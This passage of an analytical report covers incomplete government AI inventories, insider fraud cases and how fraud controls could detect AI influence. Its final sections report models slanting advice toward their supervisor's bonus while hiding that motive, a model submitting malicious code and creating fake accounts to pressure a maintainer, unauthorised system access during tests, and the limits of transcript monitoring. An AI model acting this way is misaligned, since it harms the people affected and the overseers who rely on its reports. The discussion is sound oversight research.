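The court also found that organisations have a reason to interpret definitions in their own favour. The EU's AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems and hardly any on minimal-risk ones, and organisations classify many of their systems themselves. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), describes three organisations that compared fingerprints by computer. One classed its system as minimal risk, another as limited and the third as high. All three could be right, because the category depends on what the organisation uses the system for. But an organisation could also choose the reading that avoids extra work, without lying. The court did not check the answers, so its total of 433 counts only the systems that organisations knew about and chose to report.

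### Systems that reach the list years late

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, listed ten uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Much of the growth came from new uses, since the IRS had started 84 of the 126 in the previous three years, but the agency was also finding older uses it had not listed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, found 43 uses that had begun before August 2022 but did not enter the internal list until 2023 or later. The IRS began a later project, a tool for spotting possible insider threats among users of its systems, in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025.

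IRS officials explained that the rules on what to list in an AI inventory kept changing, and that it took time to tell everyone about them. In 2023, for example, federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model (a common statistical method), however simple, but in 2024 it dropped that requirement. An agency's inventory can therefore grow or shrink even if its software doesn't change.

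The delays became harder to fix because the team that maintained the list lost more than three-quarters of its staff in early 2025. The team stopped reviewing entries for quality and accepted partial ones because officials thought they were better than none. GAO found that 62 entries had at least one problem. Over a quarter of the listed uses had no stated benefit, and almost a tenth lacked basic information about their status, such as whether the system was already in operation.

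The Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans and advice, did worse. It published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although a 2020 order had required one. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* explains that from 2021 to 2023 officials believed they had nothing to report because they had not asked anyone outside the chief information officer's department. The agency was using machine learning at the time to look for fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 it compiled an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. Officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

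These two agencies are not unusual. An earlier GAO review of 23 civilian agencies recommended that 15 of them correct their inventories.

The US government listed 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies for 2025. About half, 1,818, were in use or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Sources disagree on how fast the number is growing. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the previous year's total as 1,757, which makes the increase 105%. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives it as 2,133 from 41 agencies, which fits the 70% growth reported in FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. If 15 more agencies reported in 2025, some of the increase comes from better reporting rather than greater use.

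### AI that arrives with something else

An agency can also buy AI without realising it. The IRS pays a company, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, partly using biometrics. The service used AI, but IRS officials told GAO that they had not known this. These officials were describing their own contract, whereas Huyskes's evidence of such unawareness in Italy was mostly second-hand.

As of May 2025, IRS procurement staff had not searched existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contract documents remained unexamined. A keyword search would miss some systems, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that produces it. Still, an official who had tried such a search thought it was feasible. GAO also noted that the IRS already owned contract software that could use AI to search the full text.

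Officials in the criminal investigation unit, by contrast, knew that they were using AI. The unit used several AI tools from outside suppliers to gather online information and help build criminal cases, but none of them was on the inventory in June 2025. The officials told GAO that they had not realised the inventory rules applied to tools under contract, and that federal guidance had been unclear about commercial products. They also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing sensitive information to people outside law enforcement, so the omission may have been partly a misunderstanding and partly a choice. The unit planned to add seven uses, and GAO suggested describing sensitive tools only in general terms on the main list and keeping the details on a separate one.

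The Dutch auditors heard a similar worry from one organisation, which said there was now a real chance of acquiring AI unknowingly because ordinary IT products increasingly contain it. Of the systems that organisations were using or testing, 29% were bought from outside. A few organisations could not say for certain whether they were using systems that the AI Act was about to ban.

US federal agencies don't have to list every use of AI separately. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the budget office that collects the inventories, calls this "impracticable" for off-the-shelf commercial AI. Agencies can report such products in a consolidated form and certify each year that the uses exist. This is sensible, since nobody would read a list of every employee who summarises meetings with AI. But it means the 3,611 uses leave out much of the general-purpose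 software that a benefits officer could use to draft a refusal. Agencies still have to list any use that federal rules class as high-impact, but they can do so only if somebody notices that an ordinary office tool is being used in that way.

### Use that staff and contractors do not disclose

An inventory also depends on people being willing to say what they use. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey covering 47 countries, is the source of the widely quoted figure that 57% of employees hide some of their use of AI at work. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that the survey included more than 32,000 workers, 58% of whom said they intentionally used AI at work. The 57% is therefore presumably a share of those users, which would be about a third of all employees.

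Even a third would be a lot, but the figure includes both someone who doesn't mention that a chatbot tidied up an email and an officer who hides that it wrote her reasons for refusing a claim. Only the second case matters much for who decides. People who hide their use of AI may also under-report it, even in a survey.

Other answers in the survey suggest that the hidden use is not all trivial. About 43% of employees said they at least sometimes felt unable to complete their work without AI, and 49% said they had relied on it for a task instead of learning to do it themselves. Most used free public tools, so employers can't find this use by searching their contracts.

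Clearer rules look like a more promising response for employers than more training. In advanced economies, only half of employees whose organisations use AI said there were policies on using it responsibly, so some of the others may hide their use because they don't know what is allowed. Among employees with AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without, and frequency of use did not fully explain the difference. People who know AI well may trust it more, or they may have formed their habits before their employer wrote any rules.

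Outside consultants can also bring undisclosed AI into government work. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works, including a book attributed to a colleague of his. It also contained an invented quotation from the court case that had ended Robodebt. Deloitte repaid part of its fee, and the corrected version disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI. The department itself had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account, so an inventory could have listed the tool correctly without showing that it was used in writing the report.

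The same year, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland, found citations to non-existent papers in a health workforce plan for which the provincial government had paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the plan, only to support a small number of citations. If so, the AI may have had little effect on the recommendations.

In both cases an outsider found the errors after the government had accepted and published the work. Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise that a book could not be real, and the journalists checked the references. These errors revealed the use of AI. If every citation had been real, probably nobody would have asked how Deloitte had produced the reports. As language models invent fewer sources, readers will have fewer such clues.

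Concealment needs a different response from the other causes of a bad list. Worked examples and a central team can settle what counts as a system, dated entries can show how long each system took to reach the list, and suppliers can be made to disclose the AI in their products. None of this helps much with an officer who uses a chatbot on her own phone and expects trouble if she admits it. The Netherlands Court of Audit left such personal use out of its count. An anonymous survey can estimate how common the practice is, but not which decisions it affected.

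### A complete list would still not show who decides

Suppose the invented benefits office kept a perfect inventory of its AI systems. The entry for its scoring system would include the supplier, the purpose, the data used and the fact that an officer reviews every claim. The entry would still be accurate in the fourth year, when officers had almost stopped going against the score, so the inventory would not show that authority had shifted from the officers to the system.

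California's inventory is unusually detailed, but it has the same limitation. The law requires it to include systems that assist human decisions as well as those that replace them, and most entries describe their systems as assisting. For example, the exam monitor "helps determine" whether a student is cheating. The employment department states that humans review all output from its fraud detection system, but does not report how often they disagree with it.

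The three prison and parole systems differ considerably in how much they leave to staff. Staff can override what COMPAS suggests. They have less room for judgement with the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts from a person's age, gender and criminal record whether they will commit another crime. A top score of 5 excludes a prisoner from two programmes that prepare people for release, and leads to stricter supervision on parole. The prisons department cannot change a score that the system has calculated automatically, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

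The third system recommends how severely to respond when someone breaks the conditions of parole. Parole agents can choose a different response, but they have to give reasons. The inventory mentions no such requirement for agents who follow the recommendation. Managers receive a report on departures from the tool's recommendations, which they use partly to "monitor adherence to the tool". The department already collects much of what an outsider would need to calculate an override rate, but the inventory does not include these data. Managers who use the report to check adherence will worry about agents who depart from the tool too often, rather than agents who always follow it.

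A tool can also gain influence without getting a new entry in the AI inventory. The IRS built one of its models to select tax returns for research audits. Two other parts of the agency now use it to choose which taxpayers to audit for suspected non-compliance, but all three uses share one entry. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks might differ. IRS officials disagreed, arguing that the goal was similar in each case. Their argument makes sense if the inventory is a list of software, but it is much weaker if the inventory is meant to show where software affects people.

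More columns in the inventory would help, such as where staff use each tool and how often they override its advice. But an override rate alone doesn't show who decides, so an auditor would also need the tests of influence discussed later. To trace a single refusal, she would need records of that decision, which some laws now require. She can use the inventory to choose which systems to examine, but it includes only those that somebody knew about and was willing to list.

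## How do insider frauds stay hidden, and what exposes them?

Employees who steal from their employer keep their transactions out of the records that colleagues check, or disguise them there, much as staff may leave an AI tool off an inventory. Investigators have solved thousands of these frauds, and accountants use a standard set of controls against them. The next section tries those controls on AI.

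### How long frauds last, and who finds them

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected such cases since 1996. For its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), it asked its certified examiners about frauds in which someone stole from or cheated their own employer. Each examiner was invited to describe the largest one they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The usable cases came from 143 countries and territories, but 43% were in the United States and Canada.

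The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were found within six months, while one in twenty ran for more than five years. The median rose with rank, from 8 months for ordinary employees to 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives, who can more easily override controls or discourage questions.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audit, the next most common means of detection, exposed 15%. Employees provided over half of the tips and customers about a fifth. External auditors found no more than 3% of the frauds, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts audited externally. External audits mainly serve other purposes, so a clean one is weak evidence that nobody is stealing.

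Frauds that surveillance or automated monitoring caught had lasted six or seven months, and those that account reconciliation caught had lasted eight. Frauds exposed by tips had lasted 12 months, and those the police told the organisation about had lasted 24. These durations don't only measure how fast each method works, because the police may hear mostly about older frauds that every other method has already missed.

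Organisations with a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline or web form, detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. This fits the volunteer's dilemma described earlier. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, which does little to expose the fraud if the supervisor is committing it.

Median losses were similar in organisations with fewer than 100 employees ($126,000) and those with 10,000 or more ($123,000), and slightly lower in between. This might suggest that size alone doesn't make fraud harder to see, but the comparison covers only frauds that somebody found, so it cannot show whether large organisations miss more fraud. Large organisations also have many more controls, which may compensate for their complexity. For example, 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline,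 compared with 24% of smaller ones. Small organisations can be opaque too, because one trusted person may handle all the money.

### The comptroller of Dixon

Dixon, Illinois, has fewer than 16,000 residents. Rita Crundwell joined its finance department in 1970, while still in high school, and became its comptroller and treasurer in 1983. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, she stole $53.7 million from the city over two decades, or about $3,400 for each resident.

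In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She called it RSCDA, short for "Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account", though the city had no such account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with her describes how she used it on 8 September 2009. She wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 from two city accounts and paid both into the city's genuine Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a $350,000 cheque from the fund, payable to "Treasurer", and paid it into the secret account. She then moved $225,000 to her horse business to cover a cheque for a quarter horse. To account for the $350,000, she made a fake State of Illinois invoice for a sewer project.

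Crundwell could move money between accounts, sign the cheques and explain the city's finances to its council. She also collected the city's post, so nobody else saw the secret account's statements. Auditors examined the accounts and the council examined the budget, but she gave the auditors 159 fake invoices and told budget meetings that the city was short of money because of the weak economy and late payments from the state. In her plea she admitted that the theft was "part of the reason" for the shortfalls, which suggests that the state really was paying late. A partly true excuse is hard to expose, because a council member who checked it would have found the late payments. People in Dixon knew she was wealthy, but Wirepoints' *How the Largest Municipal Fraud in U.S. History was Committed in Illinois* reports that they assumed the money came from breeding horses.

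In 2011 Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave in addition to her four paid weeks. The employee who stood in for her asked for all of the city's bank statements, noticed the RSCDA account and took its records to the mayor, who had never heard of the account. The mayor went to the authorities that autumn, and she was arrested in April 2012.

Crundwell's absence alone did not expose the fraud. On earlier holidays, she had asked a relative or a colleague to pick up the post and set her own mail aside, including the secret statements. The fraud came to light because her replacement asked for every statement, including those that these arrangements would have kept hidden.

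### The tax office in Washington, D.C.

Harriette Walters managed a unit in Washington's Office of Tax and Revenue that handled property tax adjustments. Over about 18 years she issued 226 false property tax refunds worth more than $48.1 million, and a judge sentenced her to 17½ years in prison (The Washington Times, 2009).

Walters had help inside and outside the office. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal and local law enforcement officials announce arrests and raids* (2007), she and other city employees prepared or approved the false requests, and most of the cheques went into the accounts of sham companies that her relatives controlled, such as "Helmet Plumbing and Heating". A bank might have questioned large city cheques to such companies, but an assistant bank manager deposited 61 of them, worth $17.9 million, and received at least $366,000 for it, according to the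 U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Bank Manager Sentenced to Over 6 Years in Prison* (2009).

The D.C. Council commissioned an inquiry from the law firm WilmerHale and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. They interviewed more than 70 people and reviewed the paperwork for 26,000 refunds, according to the Washington Examiner's *Incompetence, inattention in D.C* (2008). A WilmerHale partner said the scheme was remarkable for its "simplicity". The Washington Times (2008) reported that the inquiry partly blamed a lack of formal policies and procedures governing property tax refunds. Some controls existed, but the Washington Examiner's *Probe* reports that a senior official had relied on managers, none of whom had a "good understanding or recollection" of them.

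The warnings at Dixon were met with plausible excuses, but those in Washington mostly failed to reach anyone who would have asked for an explanation. Staff in the tax office passed around rumours about Walters, including one that she was a drug dealer, but none of these went up the chain of command. The inquiry described a "culture of silence", and Washington City Paper's *Harriette Walters* (2008) gives Walters's own mantra as "Snitches get stitches". Several agencies outside the office had also seen parts of the fraud, but none could see the whole. The Washington Examiner's *Report urges independent, anti-corruption post* explains that none of them was working with the others.

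The fraud ended on 7 November 2007, when about 100 federal and local agents carried out searches and arrested Walters and four others. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what first aroused suspicion. By then they had identified about 42 false refunds worth some $16 million, a third of the eventual total. Investigators found the rest once they knew what to look for.

The office's problems continued after the fraud was exposed. A tax examiner began issuing false refunds to herself and others a few months before the arrests and continued until January 2011, The Washington Times (2011) reported. She stole more than $414,000 through 58 refunds. Three years after Walters's arrest, KPMG auditors found little to stop one employee from preparing, reviewing and approving certain vouchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gandhi defends himself against audit*. A former head of the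 internal audit unit later testified that he had felt pressure to keep critical audits in draft, which kept them from the public, NBC Washington reported.

The city also received a clean audit opinion on its accounts for 2007, the year of the arrests. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee explained that the auditors had done extra testing to satisfy themselves that the problem was confined to property tax refunds, and that they rated the tax office's operations a material weakness. Someone who looked only at the opinion would have missed the material weakness.

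### A trader at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel's job at the French bank Société Générale was to trade turbo warrants, a kind of option, while hedging the bank's risk. Instead, he secretly bet on the direction of share prices and indexes. The bank's internal inspectors reconstructed the fraud in *Mission Green* (2008). His hidden positions were worth up to €15 million in 2005 and reached €30 billion in October 2007. By the end of that year he had made €1.5 billion, and had to hide the profits as well as the risk. In January 2008 he built up a €49 billion position, which the bank lost €6.4 billion closing. After subtracting his earlier profits, the net loss was €4.9 billion.

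Kerviel made his bets look harmless by entering fake trades that appeared to cancel them out. The inspectors found 947. He had to remove each one before anybody asked the supposed other party to confirm it, so he favoured trades with a distant start date, which banks confirm only a few days before that date. He would then cancel these and enter new ones. He also hid profits by recording fake losses. In March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 each and selling the same number at €53, for a fake loss of €22.7 million.

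On paper, the bank separated duties well. Traders made deals, a "middle office" in another division recorded and checked them, and the accounting and risk departments did further checks. But Kerviel could do several of these jobs himself. The software let him enter accounting provisions, a task normally left to assistants, and these temporarily concealed his profits. After his manager resigned in January 2007, his desk had no direct supervisor for two and a half months, and in March he validated the earnings of his own main trading account. The middle-office assistant meant to check his work entered almost 15% of the fake trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion and left the question to the courts, although *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* reports that the bank's investigation found no evidence of an accomplice.

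The bank's systems and staff raised 93 alerts, according to the same article. In November 2007, Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded, wrote to ask about his strategy, noting that he had bought 6,000 futures contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The compliance staff asked his manager to verify his explanation, but the manager did not react. Nobody looked closely at the €25 million Kerviel declared in earnings from trading on the bank's own account, of which the inspectors could attribute only about €3 million to legitimate trades.

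When staff questioned a trade, Kerviel would lie, forge an email or cancel the trade. Cancelling worked particularly well because it removed the anomaly, so the person asking could close the query. The inspectors found that control staff had nearly always followed their procedures but had not systematically looked any further. NASA's reviewers, described earlier, had likewise completed every required step. Kerviel's new manager also lacked trading experience, and *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* adds that the controls were fragmented between business units. Kerviel could therefore give each department a different story without anyone comparing them.

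Eight fake contracts led to the fraud's discovery. At the end of 2007 their counterparty was another part of the Société Générale group, so the daily report on counterparty risk left them out. In early January Kerviel changed the counterparty to an outside firm. On 7 January the risk department's figures showed an enormous exposure to that firm, which staff took for an error. An employee asked Kerviel to explain, and later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the contracts on 9 January. The alert disappeared the next day, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

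But the accounting department was calculating how much capital the bank had to hold, using a copy of the data from 8 January that still included the contracts Kerviel had cancelled. On 15 January the calculation gave an implausibly high result, and the accountants wanted to know why the contracts had existed. Over three days he gave them explanations they could not follow, named a different counterparty and produced another forged email. On Saturday 19 January the bank telephoned the new counterparty and discovered that the deal was fictitious. It found the €49 billion position the next day.

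Most of this comes from the bank's inspectors, and the bank had an interest in showing that Kerviel had deceived it. Orange, writing for the French news site Mediapart, reports that an expert witness for the prosecuting authorities raised questions about a €2.2 billion tax rebate the bank received after the losses, and about whether wanting to keep it influenced the bank's decision to pursue him. Even so, the inspectors' account is unflattering to the bank's managers.

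### What the standard controls would have revealed

In Dixon and at Société Générale, the fraud ended when someone obtained information that the fraudster had not prepared and could not alter. The standard controls make this routine, so an organisation does not have to depend on a curious stand-in or a leftover copy of the data.

Under segregation of duties, no one person may start, approve, record and check the same transaction, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Dixon could have benefited from this rule without hiring more staff. If someone else had opened the post, the first statement could have exposed the secret account in 1991. A second signature on the cheques would probably have helped less, because Crundwell could have shown the other signatory a fake invoice.

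In the other two cases, several people already shared the work. Walters involved some of her colleagues, and Kerviel's assistant sometimes repeated what Kerviel told him. When another member of the middle office asked about a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant put the question to Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. To the person asking, the answer seemed to come from an independent department, but a second person adds no check if he relies on the same source as the first. About half of ACFE's cases involved more than one perpetrator. Frauds by three or more people cost a median of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for those by one person, but did not last longer.

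Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing that come from different sources. Dixon's auditors could match payments to invoices, but Crundwell had produced both. The fraud would have come out if someone had asked Illinois whether it had received $350,000 for a sewer project, or had compared the city's list of accounts with the bank's. In Washington, someone could have compared each refund with what the property's owner had paid. Société Générale carried out many reconciliations, but often asked Kerviel to explain the differences. After the fraud, the inspectors compared the futures in his trading system on 18 January with those held at the depositary and found 24 fake trades.

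Compulsory leave requires an employee to stay away while somebody else does the whole job. It works best against frauds that need constant attention. Crundwell had to intercept statements and Kerviel had to keep replacing fake trades, so a fortnight in which they could not intervene might well have exposed either of them. Kerviel seems to have avoided that risk. On four occasions a senior manager formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanation that it had to do with his father's death. Leave would have been less effective against Walters, because a false refund needed no further work once a relative had banked the cheque. Her replacement would have had to check old refunds as well as new ones to find the fraud.

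Job rotation moves people to different posts permanently, so their successors inherit the files and have more time to notice something odd. A new head of Walters's unit who was not one of her accomplices would have had reason to ask why it sent so much money to plumbing and home services companies. But rotation also removes experience. Société Générale gave Kerviel a new supervisor in April 2007, and the fraud grew because that supervisor did not know what a trader's figures should look like. It makes more sense to rotate the person handling the money than the person who understands how to check it. Small organisations may have too few staff to rotate, and only 8% of those with fewer than 100 employees in ACFE's study had a policy of rotation or compulsory leave.

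A surprise audit leaves no time to prepare documents. Kerviel knew that his bank checked provisions only at the end of the month. On 10 January 2008 his assistant entered a provision for nearly €1.5 billion, and it was gone by 18 January. An auditor visiting between those dates would have found a provision roughly a thousand times larger than any but the most exceptional ones. Crundwell might have had invoices ready even for an unexpected visit, so the auditor would still have needed to contact the state or the bank.

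In Washington, a modest random sample would have had a fair chance of including a false refund. Suppose, for illustration, that all 226 false refunds were among the 26,000 that the inquiry reviewed. About 0.87% of the reviewed refunds would then be false, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0087)^100, or about 58%. A sample of 300 would raise this to about 93%. An auditor who began with the largest refunds would probably have needed far fewer, because the false ones averaged more than $200,000. The auditor would also have had to ask the taxpayers about the refunds, because the people committing the fraud supplied the office's paperwork.

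### How far to trust the figures

In ACFE's study, frauds were shorter where organisations used these controls, but this correlation does not prove that the controls were the reason. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months in organisations that carried out surprise audits, compared with 16 in those that did not, and losses were half as large. With job rotation or compulsory leave, the median was also 8 months, against 12 without. Organisations with a written code of conduct also had half the median loss of those without one, yet a document is unlikely to have achieved this by itself. Organisations that write codes probably also tend to have hotlines, auditors and attentive managers, and the study's comparisons do not separate their effects.

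A control can also shorten the median duration without stopping any fraud sooner. Suppose an organisation takes 12 months to find one large fraud and 24 to find another, for a median of 18. It then introduces monitoring that catches three petty thefts after two months each. The median for all five cases is now two months, although the large frauds still lasted 12 and 24 months. Asking examiners only for their largest case reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some examiners will have seen only petty thefts.

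Some of the study's figures also conflict. It gives the median loss in frauds that the police uncovered as $890,000 in one place and $500,000 in another. Small differences between its categories therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between 8 months for employees and 23 months for executives is too large to dismiss for this reason.

The study's biggest omission is the frauds that nobody has found. Crundwell stole from Dixon for more than twenty years, and any survey before the autumn of 2011 would have counted the city as free of fraud. If undiscovered frauds tend to last longer than the others, the true median is above 12 months. The study also excludes cases in which the investigator could not identify a culprit, and those may well come from the organisations with the worst records. Court cases are an even narrower selection, because organisations reported only 54% of the frauds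 in the study to the police. A third of those that did not report said they feared bad publicity.

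## Would the methods that expose fraud also expose AI influence?

Rita Crundwell took money from Dixon, and the bank's records could show that it was gone. If a scoring system gradually takes over the decisions in the invented benefits office, no money goes missing and there may be no culprit, so the accountants' controls have to detect something else. Some of these controls adapt well, but others depend on several people seeing the work and judging it for themselves.

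### Who is left to give a tip?

Tips, mostly from employees, exposed more of the frauds in ACFE's study than any other method. Employees can tip someone off only if something looks out of place to them. In the benefits office, all forty officers work from the same score, so none of them looks out of place to the others. A recruit from an office without the system would be more likely to notice its influence.

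If software also takes over neighbouring jobs, there are even fewer witnesses. Suppose the office automates its post room, its complaints desk and the sample checks that team leaders used to make. Most of the people who did this work were not there to catch mistakes, but they saw files, and one of them might have remarked that the refusals looked odd. People proposing the automation are unlikely to mention this loss.

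AI companies have gone much further in this direction than any benefits office. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have published about using AI agents for their own research. At Anthropic, AI monitors check transcripts of what the agents do. They flag one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. This means people read at most about one in a million of all the transcripts.

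AI monitoring produces more flags than any fraud hotline has produced tips, but hardly any of them reach a person. Software also filters and summarises the flags before anyone chooses which ones to read. Fifty well-chosen transcripts may well be more useful than fifty random ones, but someone who reads only the chosen ones cannot tell what the filter left out. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies have handed decision-making over to AI less than any other function, and that people still approve the major steps.

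### The second record of a judgement

Reconciliation needs a second, independent record, and a refused claim has no bank statement to compare it with. The system's explanation of its score is a poor substitute because the system produced both, just as Crundwell produced both the cheques and the invoices.

A better second record is the judgement of someone who has not seen the first. An officer could write down her decision before the score appears, or a colleague could decide the same claim without seeing the score. Appeal rulings also help, though they come late and cover only the people who appealed.

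Honest judgements differ, so a mismatch between two officers is much weaker evidence of a problem than a mismatch in a ledger. Unusually high agreement can be more revealing. Suppose two officers working separately, without the score, disagree on 15 claims in 100. When they can see the score, each goes against it on 2 in 100. They can now disagree with each other on at most 4, because they give the same answer whenever both follow the score. That is at least 11 fewer disagreements per 100 claims, and the score is the obvious explanation. The score may have helped both officers notice a fact they would otherwise have missed, so the comparison reveals influence without showing whether it is harmful. The office would also need to know how often officers disagreed without the score, which it never recorded.

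### A fortnight without the system

Switching off a scoring system for a fortnight would show how the office decides without the score. It would not expose a secret, as compulsory leave might have done in Dixon, because a scoring system has no post to intercept. At fifteen claims a day each, forty officers would decide 6,000 claims in ten working days, which is enough to detect a change of two or three percentage points in the refusal rate if the claims resemble those of the previous fortnight.

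Interpreting the result is harder. If refusals fell sharply, the score had probably been causing some of them, rightly or wrongly. If nothing changed, the director still couldn't be sure that his officers had been deciding for themselves. Officers who learned the job with the score in front of them may go on refusing the claims it would have flagged, and they would still have chatbots on their phones during the pause. A backlog could mean only that the software saves time. Withholding the score on a random selection of claims would disrupt the office less and give a fairer comparison.

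The director might learn most before the fortnight begins. If his managers say the office could not manage ten days without the system, he knows he cannot take the decisions back at short notice, even if the manual says officers have the final word.

### Two checkers, one model

Segregation of duties assumes that the person who checks a decision reasons independently of the person who made it. Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to draft decisions, and an audit unit under another director uses the same model to check them. The organisation chart shows two separate units, but if the model misreads a certain kind of tenancy agreement, it will probably misread it both times.

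*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of AI agents built on the same model were correlated across 50 forecasting questions. The correlation was about 0.68, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the agents always fail together. With a correlation of ρ, n forecasters are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to fewer than 1.5. A simulated market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

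Using a different supplier's model for the checks helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers measured error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. Two forecasters who both reasonably put an event at 70% therefore share a large error if it doesn't happen. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one compares them with. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree often, even if neither depends on the other.

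Human checkers also share mistakes on hard files. The benefits office needs to know whether a second model repeats more of the first one's errors than a second officer would, and these correlations don't show this. But they give an auditor a reason to ask what each checker relies on, as somebody should have asked about Kerviel's assistant.

### Influence that looks like good service

Fraudsters often give themselves away by how they spend the money. Dixon's residents saw Crundwell's wealth, even if they explained it away. An AI system has no change in lifestyle to notice. Often nobody intended its influence, so investigators have no lie to catch. The people it influences may also be very satisfied with it.

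*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether an AI adviser's recommendations depend on whom it reports to. In 5,757 trials, eight models were asked to advise a fictional company on whether to fund an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company would narrowly clear that target, and in others it would miss by $30,000 unless it cut spending on research or marketing. All the models were told to be objective. Two sentences of the instructions varied, telling the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

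When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, and models reporting to the auditor an extra 4.3%. There was no such effect for an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus. In one trial, the model calculated in its working notes that ending a research programme would secure the bonus, and added that the bonus should not drive the decision. It advised the chief executive to end the programme, giving business reasons and not mentioning the bonus.

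The effect is modest. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, but it is significant when the comparison also includes the board. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect. A follow-up with four models is more persuasive. A bonus for the model's own supervisor raised the recommended cuts by 12.2 percentage points, while a bonus for another executive raised them by only 4.2. So and Imas do not claim that the models intended anything.

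This would serve the chief executive well. He gets a clear recommendation that has respectable reasons behind it and happens to suit him. The shareholders lose the research programme, but they never see the advice, and a reconciliation of the accounts would show no money missing.

### What software allows that people do not

Investigators can also test software on the same case repeatedly, which they can't do with a human adviser, who would remember it. For example, So and Imas put the same case to their models thousands of times and changed two sentences. The benefits office could likewise run last year's claims through its system with one fact changed, if it had kept the claims and the version of the software that scored them.

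In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI investigated using replay, which meant rebuilding the situation in simulation and running it again. Société Générale's inspectors could question a trader's colleagues about what he did, but they couldn't recreate the situation to see whether he would do it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This finding shows why an auditor should not accept a model's account of itself as the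 second record of its judgement.

Logs are another advantage, if somebody searches them properly. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

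Evidence of that fourth incident had existed for about seven months before it came to light. Much as in the Dixon fraud, it emerged when somebody put together a fuller set of records than the usual checks required. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, considers current systems relatively bad at hiding what they do, but warns that logs help only if the system being logged cannot tamper with them.

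A benefits office has these advantages only if its contract provides them. If the supplier keeps the logs, deletes old versions and decides when the system may be paused, the office may find it harder to investigate its software than its staff.

### Surprise audits of a system that expects them

An auditor who arrives unannounced hopes to see people working as they normally do. A simple scoring formula is easy to check this way because it gives the same result for the same claim whether or not anyone is watching. But a capable language model may detect when a situation looks like a test.

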